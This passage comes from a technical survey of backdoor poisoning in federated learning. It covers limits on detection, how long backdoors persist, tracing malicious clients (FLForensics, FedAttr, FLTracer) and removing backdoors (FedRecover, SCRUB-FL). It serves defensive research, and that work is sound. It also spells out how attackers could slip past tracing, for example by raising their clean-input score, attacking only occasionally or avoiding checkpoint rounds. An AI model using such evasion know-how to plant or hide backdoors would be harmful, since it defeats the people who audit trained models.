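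If an efficient algorithm can learn a type of model from examples, an efficient defence also exists, provided that $\varepsilon$ is small enough. Defence can even be easier than learning, as with decision trees. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. When inputs are uniformly distributed, the defender only has to check whether the series is suspiciously long, which takes no longer than running the tree once.

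The negative result concerns Boolean circuits of polynomial size, a class that includes any efficient computation. It assumes that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. The latter scrambles programs so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs a scrambled version came from. Under these assumptions, an attacker can build circuits for which no efficient defender does noticeably better than guessing. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce this construction, though a trained model could be hard to interpret in a looser sense.

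Neither result transfers easily to a federated image classifier. A neural network's VC dimension is usually at least on the order of its number of weights. For the model with 2.7 million weights discussed earlier, the bound would be useful only if the backdoor affected far fewer than one in 40 million ordinary inputs. Green cars are much more common than that, and the attacker chose them deliberately. A picture with an added patch isn't drawn at random from the normal inputs.

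None of these defences uses a record of training, but Christiano and colleagues point out that such a record could help. In their obfuscated example, a defender who had a secret value used to build the model could easily spot the trigger. They call for research on defenders who know more about how a model was made. This is the strongest theoretical support here for keeping a training record, but it is limited because a defender learns much less from a client's update than from the attacker's secrets.

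### A pass applies to one version of the model

Even the result of a perfect test would apply only to the weights tested. A malicious client selected in the next round could plant a backdoor immediately, as the attacker did in Bagdasaryan et al. An operator who tests the model at convergence and then lets clients keep updating it has no test result for the version in use.

Backdoors can also weaken after a test. Wan and colleagues measured how long their four attacks lasted once the attackers stopped and only honest clients trained the model for another 50 rounds. They describe the results as accuracy on the main task, but the column heading and starting values show that the table lists attack success.

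Two of the attacks only poisoned data, and both faded quickly. One changed labels, and its success rate fell from 47% to 15% in ten rounds. The other split a trigger among clients, and its rate fell from 57% to 23% over the same period. An attack that manipulated clients' local models fell from 72% to 43% after ten rounds and to 13% after 50. The most durable attack replaced the global model when it was close to convergence. Its success rate was 80% at first, 65% after ten rounds and still 50% after 50 rounds.

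The experiment shows that waiting for a backdoor to fade is an unreliable remedy. The fading slowed over time. If the most durable backdoor had kept weakening at the rate of its first ten rounds, its success rate would have dropped to about 28% after 50 rounds, but it was still 50%. The experiment doesn't rank the attacks fairly, because the attackers controlled 10% of clients in the label attack, 20% in the split-trigger attack and 50% in the other two.

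A model with a partly faded backdoor could well pass the test even though the backdoor sometimes works. The attack on local models still worked on about one in eight triggered inputs at the end, and MM-BD missed nearly all the backdoors that were about this weak.

Testing more often would catch some backdoors before they fade, but it also makes false alarms more likely. If a server scans a clean model every 50 rounds of a 2,000-round run, and each scan has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 87%. The real figure is probably lower, because successive models are similar and the scans' errors will tend to coincide. If errors were independent, keeping the chance for the whole run at 5% would require a false alarm rate of about one in 800 per scan. A trial on 30 clean models is too small to establish a rate that low.

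## Tracing a detected backdoor to the clients that planted it

Once a server's operator has confirmed that the model has a backdoor, they may want to know which clients planted it. The final weights can't show this, because averaging the updates discards which client sent each one. Suppose twenty hospitals with equal amounts of data train for one round, and hospital 7 sends an update with a backdoor. If hospitals 7 and 12 had sent each other's updates, the average would be the same. Any test that uses only the final weights must give the same answer in both cases, so it can't identify the right hospital in both.

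Different sets of client updates can also produce the same average. For a single weight, the updates 9, 0 and 0 average to 3, and so do 3, 3 and 3, so the average alone can't show whether one attacker planted the backdoor or three did it together. Sometimes the trigger is a clue, such as when it resembles the label one hospital prints on its scans. But recognizing the resemblance requires knowledge from outside the model, and an attacker could have chosen the trigger to frame that hospital.

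### What separates one client from the rest

A server that has each client's model can divide up the average exactly. Gill, Anwar and Gulzar (2023), in *TraceFL*, start from the fact that each weight of the global model is a weighted sum of the clients' weights. The signal into each neuron is therefore a sum with one part per client, and client $k$'s part is

$$p_k \sum_i w_k^i z^i$$

Here $p_k$ is the client's share in the average, $w_k^i$ are its weights for that neuron, and $z^i$ are the neuron's inputs. TraceFL multiplies each part by how strongly the neuron affects the prediction, then adds up the parts for each client. In tests with ten clients, one of which had mislabelled data, it picked out the faulty client 99.3% of the time on average. Gill and colleagues did not test it on backdoors.

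TraceFL divides the model only among the clients of a single round. If a backdoor entered 500 rounds earlier, all the latest clients started from a model that already had it, so all their models may contain it.

Zhang, Guo and Huang (2026), in *FedAttr*, met the same difficulty when trying to identify which institutions had trained a shared language model on watermarked documents in breach of a licence. A direct check of each client's contribution flagged over 57% of the innocent clients, because the global model had already absorbed the watermark. FedAttr therefore subtracts the global model's watermark score from each client's. With this correction, it identified every violator within five rounds and flagged no innocent clients.

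FedAttr also shows that a server can sometimes do without individual updates. The server requests sums over different subsets of clients, and estimates one client's update by comparing sums that include the client with sums that don't. This works under secure aggregation, but the server must collect the sums during training, and FedAttr assumes that clients follow the protocol, which a backdoor attacker may not do. *FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2025) addresses malicious clients under secure aggregation. With either method, the server needs information that distinguishes one client from the others, which the total over all clients doesn't provide. Most tracing methods for poisoned federated models use the updates themselves, and *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) notes that they typically assume the server stored gradient information during training.

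### Following one wrong answer back through training

The tracing method introduced earlier is FLForensics, which Jia and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. It needs one input $x$ that the backdoor makes the model misclassify as $y$, along with the global models and updates that the server saved in certain rounds, called checkpoints.

To measure how far each client pushed the model towards that answer, the server uses the loss $\ell(x,y;w)$, which is low when a model with weights $w$ confidently assigns $x$ to $y$. For a small change in the weights, the gradient $\nabla\ell$ predicts the change in the loss:

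$$\ell(x,y;w_{t+1}) \approx \ell(x,y;w_t) + \nabla\ell(x,y;w_t)\cdot(w_{t+1}-w_t)$$

Adding this up over all $R$ rounds gives the total fall in the loss, which is how far training moved the model towards the wrong answer:

$$\ell(x,y;w_0)-\ell(x,y;w_R) \approx -\sum_t \nabla\ell(x,y;w_t)\cdot(w_{t+1}-w_t)$$

To judge client $i$, Jia and colleagues replace the model's actual change in each round with the change that the client's update alone would have caused. They also count only the checkpoints:

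$$s_i = -\sum_{t\in\Omega,\ i\in C_t} \alpha_t\,\nabla\ell(x,y;w_t)\cdot g_t^{(i)}$$

Here $\Omega$ is the set of checkpoints, $C_t$ is the set of clients selected in round $t$, $g_t^{(i)}$ is client $i$'s update, and $\alpha_t$ is the server's learning rate. For a model with two weights, a gradient of (3, −1) and a learning rate of 1, an update of (−2, 1) scores 7, so it pushed the model towards the wrong answer. An update of (1, 1) scores −2, so it pushed the model away from that answer.

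In the experiments, the server first rescales every update to length 1, so the score depends on an update's direction, not its size. An attacker who multiplies an update by 40 doesn't change its score.

### Honest clients with suspicious scores

An honest client can also get a high score, for example if the target class is "bird" and most of its pictures are of birds. FLForensics therefore calculates a second score, $s'_i$, in the same way but for an input without the trigger. This input can be a real picture of the target class or random pixels labelled $y$.

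An honest client with many bird pictures should score high on both inputs. An attacker should score high on the triggered input but low on the other, and the remaining honest clients should score low on both. The server separates them as follows:

1. Group clients with similar pairs of scores, using a clustering algorithm that doesn't need to know the number of groups in advance.
2. Keep the groups whose average $s$ is positive.
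3. For each of these groups, divide the sum of $s'$ by the sum of $s$.
4. Calculate the same ratio for all the kept groups combined, and use it as the threshold.
5. Flag every group whose ratio is at or below the threshold. Apply the same threshold to any client that fits no group.

Suppose two attackers each score (8, 1) and three honest clients with many birds each score (6, 6). The threshold is (2 + 18) / (16 + 18) = 20/34, or about 0.59. The server flags the attackers, whose ratio is 1/8 = 0.125, and clears the honest clients, whose ratio is 1. With only the first score, the server would have flagged all five.

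### How well it traced attackers

Jia and colleagues used 100 clients on four datasets and 40 on the fifth, a set of fruit photographs. In each case 20% of the clients were attackers, and by default all clients took part in every round. The server saved every tenth round. On the image datasets, about half of each client's pictures came from a single class.

The experiments tested three attacks. The scaling attack plants a patch or phrase and can enlarge the malicious update. ALIE ("a little is enough") plants the same kind of trigger, but the attackers optimise their updates before sending them. The edge attack uses rare inputs, as Wang and colleagues' attack did. The table gives the percentage of clients that each method correctly classified as malicious or honest. The comparison method, FLDetector, works during training.

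| Dataset | Scaling, FLForensics | Scaling, FLDetector | ALIE, FLForensics | ALIE, FLDetector | Edge, FLForensics | Edge, FLDetector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 40 | 100 | 0 | 98 | 16 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 100 | 87 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 39 |
| MNIST | 100 | 96 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 16 |
| Sentiment140 (tweets) | 98 | 2 | 100 | 1 | 97 | 8 |
| ImageNet-Fruits | 100 | 47.5 | 100 | 7.5 | 95 | 75 |

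Labeling every client honest would score 80%, and FLDetector usually scored lower. As *FedRecover* (2022) explains, this kind of detector predicts each client's next update from its earlier ones and flags clients that repeatedly deviate from the prediction. An attacker who poisons only the training data and otherwise follows the procedure may never deviate. Where FLDetector scored 0%, it misclassified every client, probably because the attackers' crafted updates were more consistent than the honest ones.

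The comparison puts FLDetector at a disadvantage. In the scaling attack, the attackers didn't enlarge their updates, which Jia and colleagues chose because it makes attackers hard to detect during training. FLDetector also has a harder task, since it must work without a misclassified input.

Trigger searches look for a small shared pattern, so they can easily miss edge backdoors. Tracing requires only one input that the backdoor affects. On CIFAR-10, FLForensics found 18 of the 20 edge attackers and flagged no honest clients.

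The second score accounted for much of the precision. Without it, accuracy under the scaling attack on CIFAR-10 dropped to 90%, because the server flagged ten honest clients. The experiment divided the clients into ten groups, each with extra images of one class, so these ten were probably the group with extra images of the target class.

The near-perfect figures come from one randomly chosen misclassified input per dataset, so they don't show how much the result depends on which input someone reports.

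### How many rounds the server must save

With 50 or 150 checkpoints, FLForensics classified every client correctly on CIFAR-10 under the scaling attack. With ten, it still found every attacker but also flagged three honest clients, which lowered its accuracy to 97%. All clients took part in every round of this test. If the server selected only a tenth of them each round, about 35% of the clients would appear in none of the ten checkpoints and would score zero whether or not they were malicious.

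Jia and colleagues tested smaller selections of clients, and accuracy stayed at 100% even with a tenth of the clients per round. But in that experiment the server saved a checkpoint every round. They didn't test sparse checkpoints together with sparse participation, which a large deployment trying to save storage would probably have.

An attack carried out in a single round, like Bagdasaryan and colleagues', is even harder to trace. A server that saves client updates only every tenth round would have a one-in-ten chance of having saved the update that planted the backdoor.

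### The assumptions behind the theorems

Jia and colleagues prove that an attacker's $s$ is at least as high as that of an honest client with little target-class data, and that the gap $s'-s$ is no larger for an attacker than for any honest client. These proofs rest on three assumptions:

- At every checkpoint, each attacker's update makes the model at least as likely to classify $x$ as $y$ as any honest client's update does. For the input without the trigger, each honest update does at least as well as any attacker's.
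- The loss changes linearly between the global model and each client's model.
- Every client takes part in every checkpoint round, and the input without the trigger is a real one from the target class.

A further theorem shows that honest clients with a lot of target-class data score at least as high as those with little, but it assumes that the clients with more of this data send updates that favour $y$ more strongly.

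The experiments show that the method can work without the third assumption. Random pixels worked about as well as real pictures, and tracing still worked when only some clients took part in each round. Jia and colleagues didn't test linearity directly. Linearity is a good approximation for tiny steps, but each client makes a full pass through its data before sending an update, and that step may be too large for it to hold.

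The first assumption is doubtful when data are non-IID. If the target class is 5, training by an honest client whose digits are all 3s and 7s probably makes the model worse at recognising 5s, while training by an attacker with plenty of genuine 5s makes it better. This breaks the assumption about the input without the trigger. FLForensics may still work, because it mainly uses the second score to separate attackers from honest clients with many images of the target class.

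But an attacker could exploit this by training on extra, correctly labelled target-class images to raise $s'$. If the two attackers in the example moved from (8, 1) to (8, 9), the threshold would be 36/34, or about 1.06. The attackers' ratio of 1.13 would exceed it, so the server would clear them and flag the three honest clients instead. Jia and colleagues tested attackers who varied their timing and triggers, but not this strategy, so it is unclear whether an attacker could reach such scores without weakening the backdoor.

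### Rare attacks

Attackers can also behave honestly most of the time. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, each of the 20 attackers attacked in any given round with a fixed probability:

| Chance of attacking in a round | Attack success rate | Attackers missed, out of 20 | Honest clients flagged, out of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 68.2% | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 61.2% | 1 | 0 |
| 50% | 54.5% | 2 | 1 |
| 20% | 20.0% | 7 | 1 |

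As attacks became rarer, both the tracing and the attacks worked less well. Jia and colleagues conclude that an attacker can evade tracing only by making the backdoor less effective. Their results broadly support this, but a third of the attackers whose backdoor worked one time in five escaped, and that success rate could be enough for an attacker who can keep trying.

The experiments with regular attacks are less informative. When malicious clients attacked every second or every fifth round, FLForensics classified all the clients correctly. When they attacked every tenth round, it found all the malicious clients but also flagged ten honest ones, and the backdoor worked only 11.6% of the time. The server saved a checkpoint every tenth round, and all three attack intervals divide evenly into ten. If the attack and checkpoint schedules started together, every saved round was an attack round,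 which would make tracing easier. An attacker who knew the checkpoint schedule could behave honestly in those rounds. Choosing checkpoints at random and keeping them secret would make this harder.

An attacker can also hide a few poisoned examples in a large honest dataset. Rose, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) point out in *UTrace* that when only about 0.1% of a participant's data is poisoned, a score based on all the data dilutes the evidence. UTrace scores each training example separately and averages only the most suspicious ones from each participant. It can do this because participants submit their data in encoded form to a group of servers, none of which can read the data, and the servers train the model jointly. A federated server has only each client's complete update, so it can't score examples separately.

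### Someone has to find the triggered input first

FLForensics uses more history than any test described so far, but it can't find a backdoor from that history alone. Without the input $x$, it can't calculate a loss and has nothing to compare the updates with.

Giving the method the wrong input is worse than giving it none, because the server can flag honest clients. The threshold is a weighted average of the groups' ratios, so at least one group always falls at or below it and is flagged. Suppose there are no attackers, the model makes an ordinary mistake, and the only group with a positive score is the three honest clients at (6, 6). Their ratio is 1, so the threshold is also 1, and the server flags all three. Similarly, when Jia and colleagues tried a 2-by-2-pixel trigger that almost never worked, FLForensics flagged ten honest clients and missed all 20 attackers.

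Before tracing, the server can run a proposed check for whether a trigger caused the error. If every kept group has a ratio between 0.2 and 5, the two inputs look alike, and the server treats the error as an ordinary one. In the earlier example, the attackers' ratio of 0.125 falls outside this range, so tracing can go ahead. The check correctly recognised 48 of 50 triggered inputs and 49 of 50 ordinary errors.

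This is the closest FLForensics comes to using history for detection. It could help a server decide whether a reported error came from a backdoor, but ordinary errors are much more common than triggered ones. If users reported 1,000 ordinary errors and ten triggered ones, the check would wrongly flag about 20 of the ordinary errors as attacks and correctly flag nine or ten of the triggered ones. About two thirds of the resulting investigations would be into errors that no attacker caused.

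Rose and colleagues stress that false accusations can have legal consequences for innocent participants. They set UTrace's threshold by training clean models and measuring the scores of ordinary errors, so that only 0.1% of those errors lead to an accusation. This would be difficult on a federated server, which can't easily train a model known to be clean.

A malicious user could also submit an input designed to incriminate someone else. Rose and colleagues assume that the people reporting errors are honest, and suggest cryptographic commitments as protection. Jia and colleagues leave specially crafted inputs to future work. Clients can also manipulate attribution through the updates they send. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (2026) studies how one client's false updates change the credit a server assigns to each participant.

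### Starting from a reconstructed trigger

A server might not have to wait for a user to report an error. If a trigger search finds a suspicious patch, the server could stamp it on a proxy image and use the result as $x$. It would then need the checkpoints only to trace the backdoor, not to find it.

None of the studies described here traces a backdoor to clients after training. *Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2023) describes the nearest example, a defence that reconstructs the trigger and target class, then scores each client by how often its model assigns triggered inputs to that class. The description fits Jia, Yuan and colleagues' *FedGame* (2023). But this defence removes suspicious updates during training, so it doesn't show that a server could trace a backdoor in a finished model this way. Jia, Fang and colleagues mention work in the opposite direction, in which investigators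 recover the trigger from several triggered inputs they have already caught.

The combination may not work as well as a real triggered input. Neural Cleanse sometimes finds a pattern quite unlike the attacker's. That pattern works on the final model, but the attackers' updates at earlier checkpoints may not have pushed the model towards it. The pattern might also be a natural shortcut that honest clients taught the model, and FLForensics could then flag those clients. The check for ordinary errors might prevent some of these accusations, but Jia and colleagues tested it only on actual misclassified inputs.

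Anyone with the checkpoints could easily run the experiment. They would plant a known backdoor, reconstruct its trigger from the final model, and run FLForensics once with the real trigger and once with the reconstructed one. If both runs identified the same clients, a server could trace an attack before the backdoor harmed anyone.

### Tracing while training continues

A server can also try to identify attackers as their updates arrive. In *FLTracer*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) use "tracing" to mean working out when an attack happened, what kind it was, and which part of an update it altered. FLTracer compares each client's update with other clients' updates from the same round and with the client's own earlier updates. For the second comparison, it uses a Kalman filter, which predicts a changing system's next state from earlier observations. If a client's update departs abruptly from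 the prediction, the server may exclude it.

This makes FLTracer less likely to mistake unusual data for an attack, because a client whose data are always unusual remains predictable. It assumes honest clients' data stay the same or change slowly. Zhang, Liu and colleagues accept that it will exclude some honest clients whose data change suddenly, such as a hospital that replaces its scanners. A client that attacks from its first round may show no sudden change, so the server would have to rely on the other comparisons.

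*Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (2026) describes a similar detector, FedMAST, which also examines individual updates during training. FedMAST can build its history from updates it has accepted as low-risk.

On non-IID data, FLTracer detected an average of over 96.88% of malicious updates and wrongly flagged fewer than 2.67% of honest ones. It works without a triggered input or a finished model. But each result applies only to the current round, and a single flag is weak evidence against a client. In a 2,000-round run that samples ten of 100 clients per round, each client takes part about 200 times, so at a 2.67% error rate an honest client would be flagged about five times.

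A server could keep a log of the flags and check it if a backdoor turned up later. A client that attacked every time it took part would have nearly 200 flags and be easy to identify, but one that attacked once, as in Bagdasaryan and colleagues' experiment, would have about six.

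## Removing the backdoor with and without stored updates

Once an operator knows which clients planted a backdoor, the surest way to remove it is to discard the global model and train a new one without those clients. If the list of attackers is complete, no poisoned updates reach the new model. Retraining requires only that list and the remaining clients' cooperation, so the operator can remove the backdoor without stored updates.

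Retraining without the attackers requires a second full training run. Every honest client has to repeat its share of the work, which may be too much for phones and small sensors, and some clients may have left since the first run. Stored updates are useful mainly because they reduce this work. An operator who can't identify the attackers can't exclude them from retraining, and has to repair the existing model instead.

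### Going back to an earlier model

A server that archived its global models could return to the last one before the attack. But as Cao and colleagues point out in *FedRecover*, the server doesn't know in which round the attack happened. In their experiments, the malicious clients attacked in every round, so the only clean model was the untrained one at the start.

If someone has found a triggered input, the server can try it on the archived models. Suppose the backdoor works from round 1,200 onwards and fails before that. The attackers may have been sending poisoned updates for hundreds of rounds before the backdoor grew strong enough to change an answer, so resuming training from round 1,199 could start with a partly formed backdoor. Going back further is safer but discards more updates from honest clients.

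Rolling back suits an attack like the one by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, which planted the whole backdoor in one round. Even then, the operator has to exclude the attacker, who could otherwise plant the backdoor again.

### Why the server can't just replay the honest updates

A server with stored updates cannot repeat the training on its own by leaving out the attackers' updates, because clients computed the honest updates for models that already contained the attackers' contributions.

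An invented model has a single weight, which starts at 0, and two clients with equal shares. A weight of 8 best fits the honest client's data, and in each round that client's update moves the weight halfway to 8. The attacker sends 24 in the first round and 9 in the second.

| | Weight after round 1 | Weight after round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original training, both clients | 14 | 17 |
| Retraining with the honest client alone | 4 | 6 |
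| Replaying the honest client's stored updates | 4 | 1 |

In round 2 of the original training, the honest client received a weight of 14 and sent −3 to pull it back towards 8. In the replay, the weight is only 4, so the same −3 moves it further from 8. This problem also occurs in real networks, where the models Cao and colleagues rebuilt from stored updates alone had accuracy close to random guessing.

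### Old sizes with new directions

FedEraser, the method by Liu and colleagues that Wan and colleagues used in their experiment, corrects the direction of each stored update. The server starts again from the initial model and works through the rounds it saved. In each one, it sends the rebuilt model to the remaining clients, which train on it briefly and return a new update $u'_i$. The server combines this with the stored update $u_i$:

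$$\tilde u_i = \lVert u_i\rVert\,\frac{u'_i}{\lVert u'_i\rVert}$$

The result has the length of the old update and the direction of the new one. In the example, the honest client's new update in round 2 points from 4 towards 8, and the stored update has length 3. The weight moves to 7, which is on the right side but slightly too far, because the length comes from a correction the client made to a poisoned model.

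The rebuild saves time because clients need only a short training run to find an update's direction. If the server saved every second round and clients train for half as long as usual, the rebuild requires a quarter of the original work, which matches the roughly fourfold speed-up that Liu and colleagues report. The clients still have to take part throughout the rebuild.

### Subtracting the attacker and repairing the damage

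Wu, Zhu and Mitra (2022), in *Federated Unlearning with Knowledge Distillation*, spare the clients this work. They start from the finished model $w_R$ and subtract everything the attacker contributed:

$$w' = w_R - \sum_t p_t\,u_t^{(a)}$$

Here $u_t^{(a)}$ is the attacker's update in round $t$, and $p_t$ is its share of that round's average. In the example, the attacker's updates counted for half, so the server subtracts 12 and 4.5 from 17 and gets 0.5. This removes the attacker's contribution but also most of the honest client's progress, because the honest client's updates went partly into correcting the attacker's.

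The server then repairs the damaged model through knowledge distillation, which requires no work from the clients. It runs unlabelled data through the old global model (the teacher) and trains the damaged model (the student) to give the same outputs.

A model with a backdoor can still act as the teacher because it gives the attacker's answer only when the trigger is present. If none of the unlabelled pictures contains the trigger, the student learns only from the teacher's normal answers and has no example of the backdoor to imitate. The student also starts from weights that no longer include the attacker's updates.

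This reasoning works well for a patch trigger but less well for a semantic backdoor. A large collection of street photographs will include some green cars. A teacher with the backdoor from Bagdasaryan and colleagues would classify them as birds, and the student would learn the same mistake. The operator could filter out these pictures, but only after learning what the trigger is.

Distillation also requires suitable data on the server. In *SCRUB-FL*, Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues (2026) consider it a strong assumption that a federated server has such data and knows which clients were malicious.

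### Estimating what honest clients would have sent

FedRecover goes back to the idea of replaying the training, but adjusts each stored update to the new model. If $\bar g$ is the update that a client sent for the old model $\bar w$, the server estimates what the client would send for the rebuilt model $\hat w$ as

$$\hat g = \bar g + \tilde H\,(\hat w - \bar w)$$

The matrix $\tilde H$ describes how the client's update changes when the model changes. In the example, the honest client's update falls by 0.5 for every unit the weight rises. The stored update was −3 at a weight of 14. At a weight of 4, the estimated update is −3 + (−0.5)(4 − 14) = 2, which takes the weight to 6, the same value as in retraining.

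The estimate is perfect here because the update changes linearly with the weight. In a neural network the relationship isn't linear, and the matrix is far too big to compute. FedRecover's clients send gradients, so the exact matrix is an average of the Hessian, which contains the second derivatives of the client's loss. For a model with 2.7 million weights, it would have over seven trillion entries.

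Cao and colleagues therefore approximate its effect with L-BFGS, a standard optimisation algorithm. L-BFGS uses a few earlier rounds in which the client computed a real update for the rebuilt model. It compares the difference between the rebuilt and original models with the difference between the client's two updates, and estimates how the client's update changes when the weights change. In the experiments, the server kept two such comparisons per client.

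Errors in the estimates can accumulate from round to round, so the server sometimes asks the clients for exact updates:

1. Warm-up: clients compute exact updates for the first 20 rounds, which gives L-BFGS its first comparisons.
2. Periodic correction: they do so again in every tenth round after that.
3. Abnormality fixing: if any value in an estimated update is above a threshold, the server asks that client for the exact update. It sets the threshold high enough that at most one in a million values in the stored updates of any round would exceed it.
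4. Final tuning: clients compute exact updates in the last five rounds.

In a run of 2,000 rounds, the scheduled requests take up 20 + 197 + 5 = 222 rounds, about 11% of the total. In one backdoor experiment, FedRecover saved each client between 88.5% and 88.9% of the work of retraining, so abnormality fixing added very little work. On a dataset of shopping records, leaving out only the last five of the scheduled rounds raised the error rate from 13% to 18%.

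The most demanding backdoor test used MNIST, with 40 attackers among 100 clients. The server combined updates with the trimmed mean, which drops the 20 highest and 20 lowest values for each weight before averaging. The attack succeeded on every triggered image. FedRecover and full retraining both reduced the success rate to 1% and produced models with a 7% error rate on clean images. FedRecover saved the clients 88% of the work on average.

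Retraining can use less communication than FedRecover if clients do more work between messages. When clients trained on 50 small batches per round instead of one, retraining used 35% less communication but over 30 times as much computation, so the stored updates mainly save clients computing time.

Cao and colleagues also prove a limit on how far FedRecover's model can end up from the retrained one. For plain averaging, with every attacker detected and no abnormality fixing, the distance eventually falls to at most

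$$\frac{\eta M}{1-\sqrt{1-\eta\mu}}\ \approx\ \frac{2M}{\mu}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $M$ is the largest error in any estimated update and $\mu$ is the minimum curvature of the clients' losses. The approximation holds when $\eta\mu$ is small. The proof assumes that each client's loss is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. Neural networks don't satisfy this, so the experiments are better evidence than the theorem.

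### When the list of attackers is wrong

FedEraser, subtraction, FedRecover and retraining all start from a list of attackers, which tracing can get wrong. FLForensics, for example, missed seven of 20 attackers when they attacked only occasionally.

Cao and colleagues tested FedRecover with up to half of the attackers missing from the list, and separately with up to half of the honest clients wrongly on it. The rebuilt model was about as accurate as one retrained with the same faulty list, except under plain averaging when the list missed 40% or more of the attackers. The savings for clients stayed about the same. But the test used an attack meant to lower overall accuracy, not a backdoor. Matching a retrained model is also not enough if the missed attackers can plant their backdoor again during retraining.

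A separate test on MNIST did use a backdoor. The attackers that the server missed enlarged their updates to make up for those it caught. The error rate on clean images rose slightly, but the attack success rate stayed low. The server used the trimmed mean, which already limits the influence of extreme values, so the result may not hold for plain averaging.

Cao and colleagues say this is because the server rarely asks for exact updates, which gives missed attackers few chances to act. That can only be part of the reason, because in all other rounds the server estimates each remaining client's update from the one it stored, and a missed attacker's stored updates were already poisoned.

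Wrongly removing an honest client does less harm to security, but the model loses what it learned from that client's data. This loss may hardly matter if there are 100 clients with similar data. But if only five hospitals took part and one of them treated most of the children, removing that hospital may make the new model much worse at reading children's X-rays.

### Excluding the attackers and training on

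The simplest remedy that needs no stored updates is to exclude the attackers and let the honest clients keep training. *BackFed* measures what happens when an attack stops, but not how well any method repairs a finished model. It assumes that the server has no clean data, which rules out most repair methods from centralised training.

In their experiment, the server used ordinary averaging, and attackers who controlled 10% of the clients poisoned a converged model for 300 rounds. Training then continued for another 300 rounds without an attack. The table shows the average attack success rate over the last 30 rounds of the attack, and how many rounds the rate stayed above 50% after the attack ended.

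| Trigger | CIFAR-10, success rate (%) | CIFAR-10, rounds above 50% | FEMNIST, success rate (%) | FEMNIST, rounds above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | 58.2 | 263 | 65.2 | 48 |
| Edge-case images | 46.6 | 0 | 91.6 | 198 |
| Optimised patch (A3FL) | 96.9 | 299 | 60.1 | 40 |
| Generated pattern (IBA) | 100.0 | 299 | 97.6 | 299 |

The backdoor using edge-case images on CIFAR-10 barely reached 50% in the first place, so its zero doesn't indicate quick recovery. The generated pattern lasted for almost the whole period on both datasets. Backdoors in language models were just as persistent. In a next-word predictor and a tweet classifier, a scaled-up attack still succeeded more than 95% of the time 200 rounds after it ended.

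The server can speed up forgetting by raising its learning rate, which determines how far each round's average moves the model. But a higher rate also lets a new attack take effect faster. The developers suggest a rate between 0.4 and 0.6 as a compromise.

### Repair with clean data

If the server has clean, labelled examples, it can fine-tune the model by training it further on those examples alone. It doesn't need an archive or to know who the attackers are. Cao and colleagues tried this on MNIST and needed about 1,000 examples to match FedRecover. The repaired model made many more mistakes when the mix of digits in the examples differed from the mix in the clients' data. A server with unrepresentative examples might therefore remove the backdoor but damage the model.

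Nguyen and colleagues describe a repair that removes neurons that stay inactive on clean data. Fine-Pruning does this first and then fine-tunes the remaining network. It works badly if the same neurons serve both the backdoor and ordinary recognition, which Wehbi and colleagues call neuron entanglement. Removing an entangled neuron weakens the backdoor but also makes the model worse at its normal task.

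A server with clean images can also train the model to ignore a trigger that Neural Cleanse has reconstructed, much as FLIP's clients do during training. If the reconstruction is good, this repair targets the backdoor directly.

Clients can make up for the server's missing data without sharing their own. In *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2020), Wu, Yang and colleagues have each client run the finished model on its own data and vote on which neurons matter for the main task. The server then suppresses the neurons that get few votes. It needs only the vote totals, so secure aggregation could hide each client's votes.

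Wehbi and colleagues object that suppressing too many neurons reduces accuracy, and that an attacker can spread a backdoor across many neurons to protect it. Malicious clients can also vote to keep the neurons their backdoor depends on.

In other methods, the server generates the data it lacks. Wehbi and colleagues describe one that uses artificial images to find the normal range of each neuron's response, then caps any response above that range. Poor images lead to caps that damage the model or leave the backdoor working. Another method trains a generator on the server to imitate triggered images, but it needs a clean reference model to label them correctly.

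### Clients that describe what looks suspicious

SCRUB-FL collects information about possible triggers during training and uses it after training ends. After its normal training in each round, a client uses two methods to search its own data for suspicious examples, one class at a time.

The first search relies on the fact that a trigger adds the same feature to many examples. The client records the model's internal response $h_j$ to each example in a class and finds the direction $v_1$ in which these responses vary most. Each example gets the score

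$$s_j = (h_j-\bar h)\cdot v_1$$

where $\bar h$ is the average response. The client flags examples that score more than 1.5 standard deviations above the class average. It also divides the responses in each class into two clusters and flags every example in the smaller one.

The client then trains a generator, a small network that produces imitations of the flagged examples, and sends it to the server with the usual update. The server averages the clients' generators in every round but doesn't use the result until training ends. At that point it generates 1,000 suspicious images and trains the global model for ten passes to minimise

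$$3\cdot\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{x\in G}\ell\big(u,\,f(x)\big)\;+\;\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{(x,y)\in R}\ell\big(y,\,f(x)\big)$$

$G$ is the set of generated images, and $u$ assigns the same probability to every class, so 10% each if there are ten. The first term trains the model not to favour any class when an input resembles a trigger. $R$ contains 500 clean, labelled images, and the second term keeps the model accurate on them. The method changes the weights but doesn't remove any neurons.

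Wehbi and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes. They used 100 clients with uneven data and selected 20 in each round. Attackers made up 20%, 30% or 40% of the clients, and each put patch triggers on 30% of its data. The attacks used a single trigger, several triggers with different target classes, or several triggers that had to appear together. The table gives averages, in per cent, over all nine combinations of attacker share and attack type.

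| Method | CIFAR-10, clean accuracy | CIFAR-10, attack success | GTSRB, clean accuracy | GTSRB, attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 81.7 | 98.4 | 96.2 | 99.1 |
| Fine-Pruning | 72.7 | 8.7 | 42.4 | 9.8 |
| Neural Cleanse | 67.0 | 12.7 | 37.3 | 8.6 |
| SCRUB-FL | 77.9 | 4.0 | 91.2 | 3.9 |

The paper's headline figures, an attack success rate as low as 3.88% with clean accuracy above 91%, are for the traffic signs. On CIFAR-10, SCRUB-FL was about as effective against the backdoor, but clean accuracy was just under 78%. SCRUB-FL lowered accuracy by four to five points compared with no defence, far less than the other repairs did. The attack success rate on CIFAR-10 hardly changed as the share of attackers rose from 20% to 40%.

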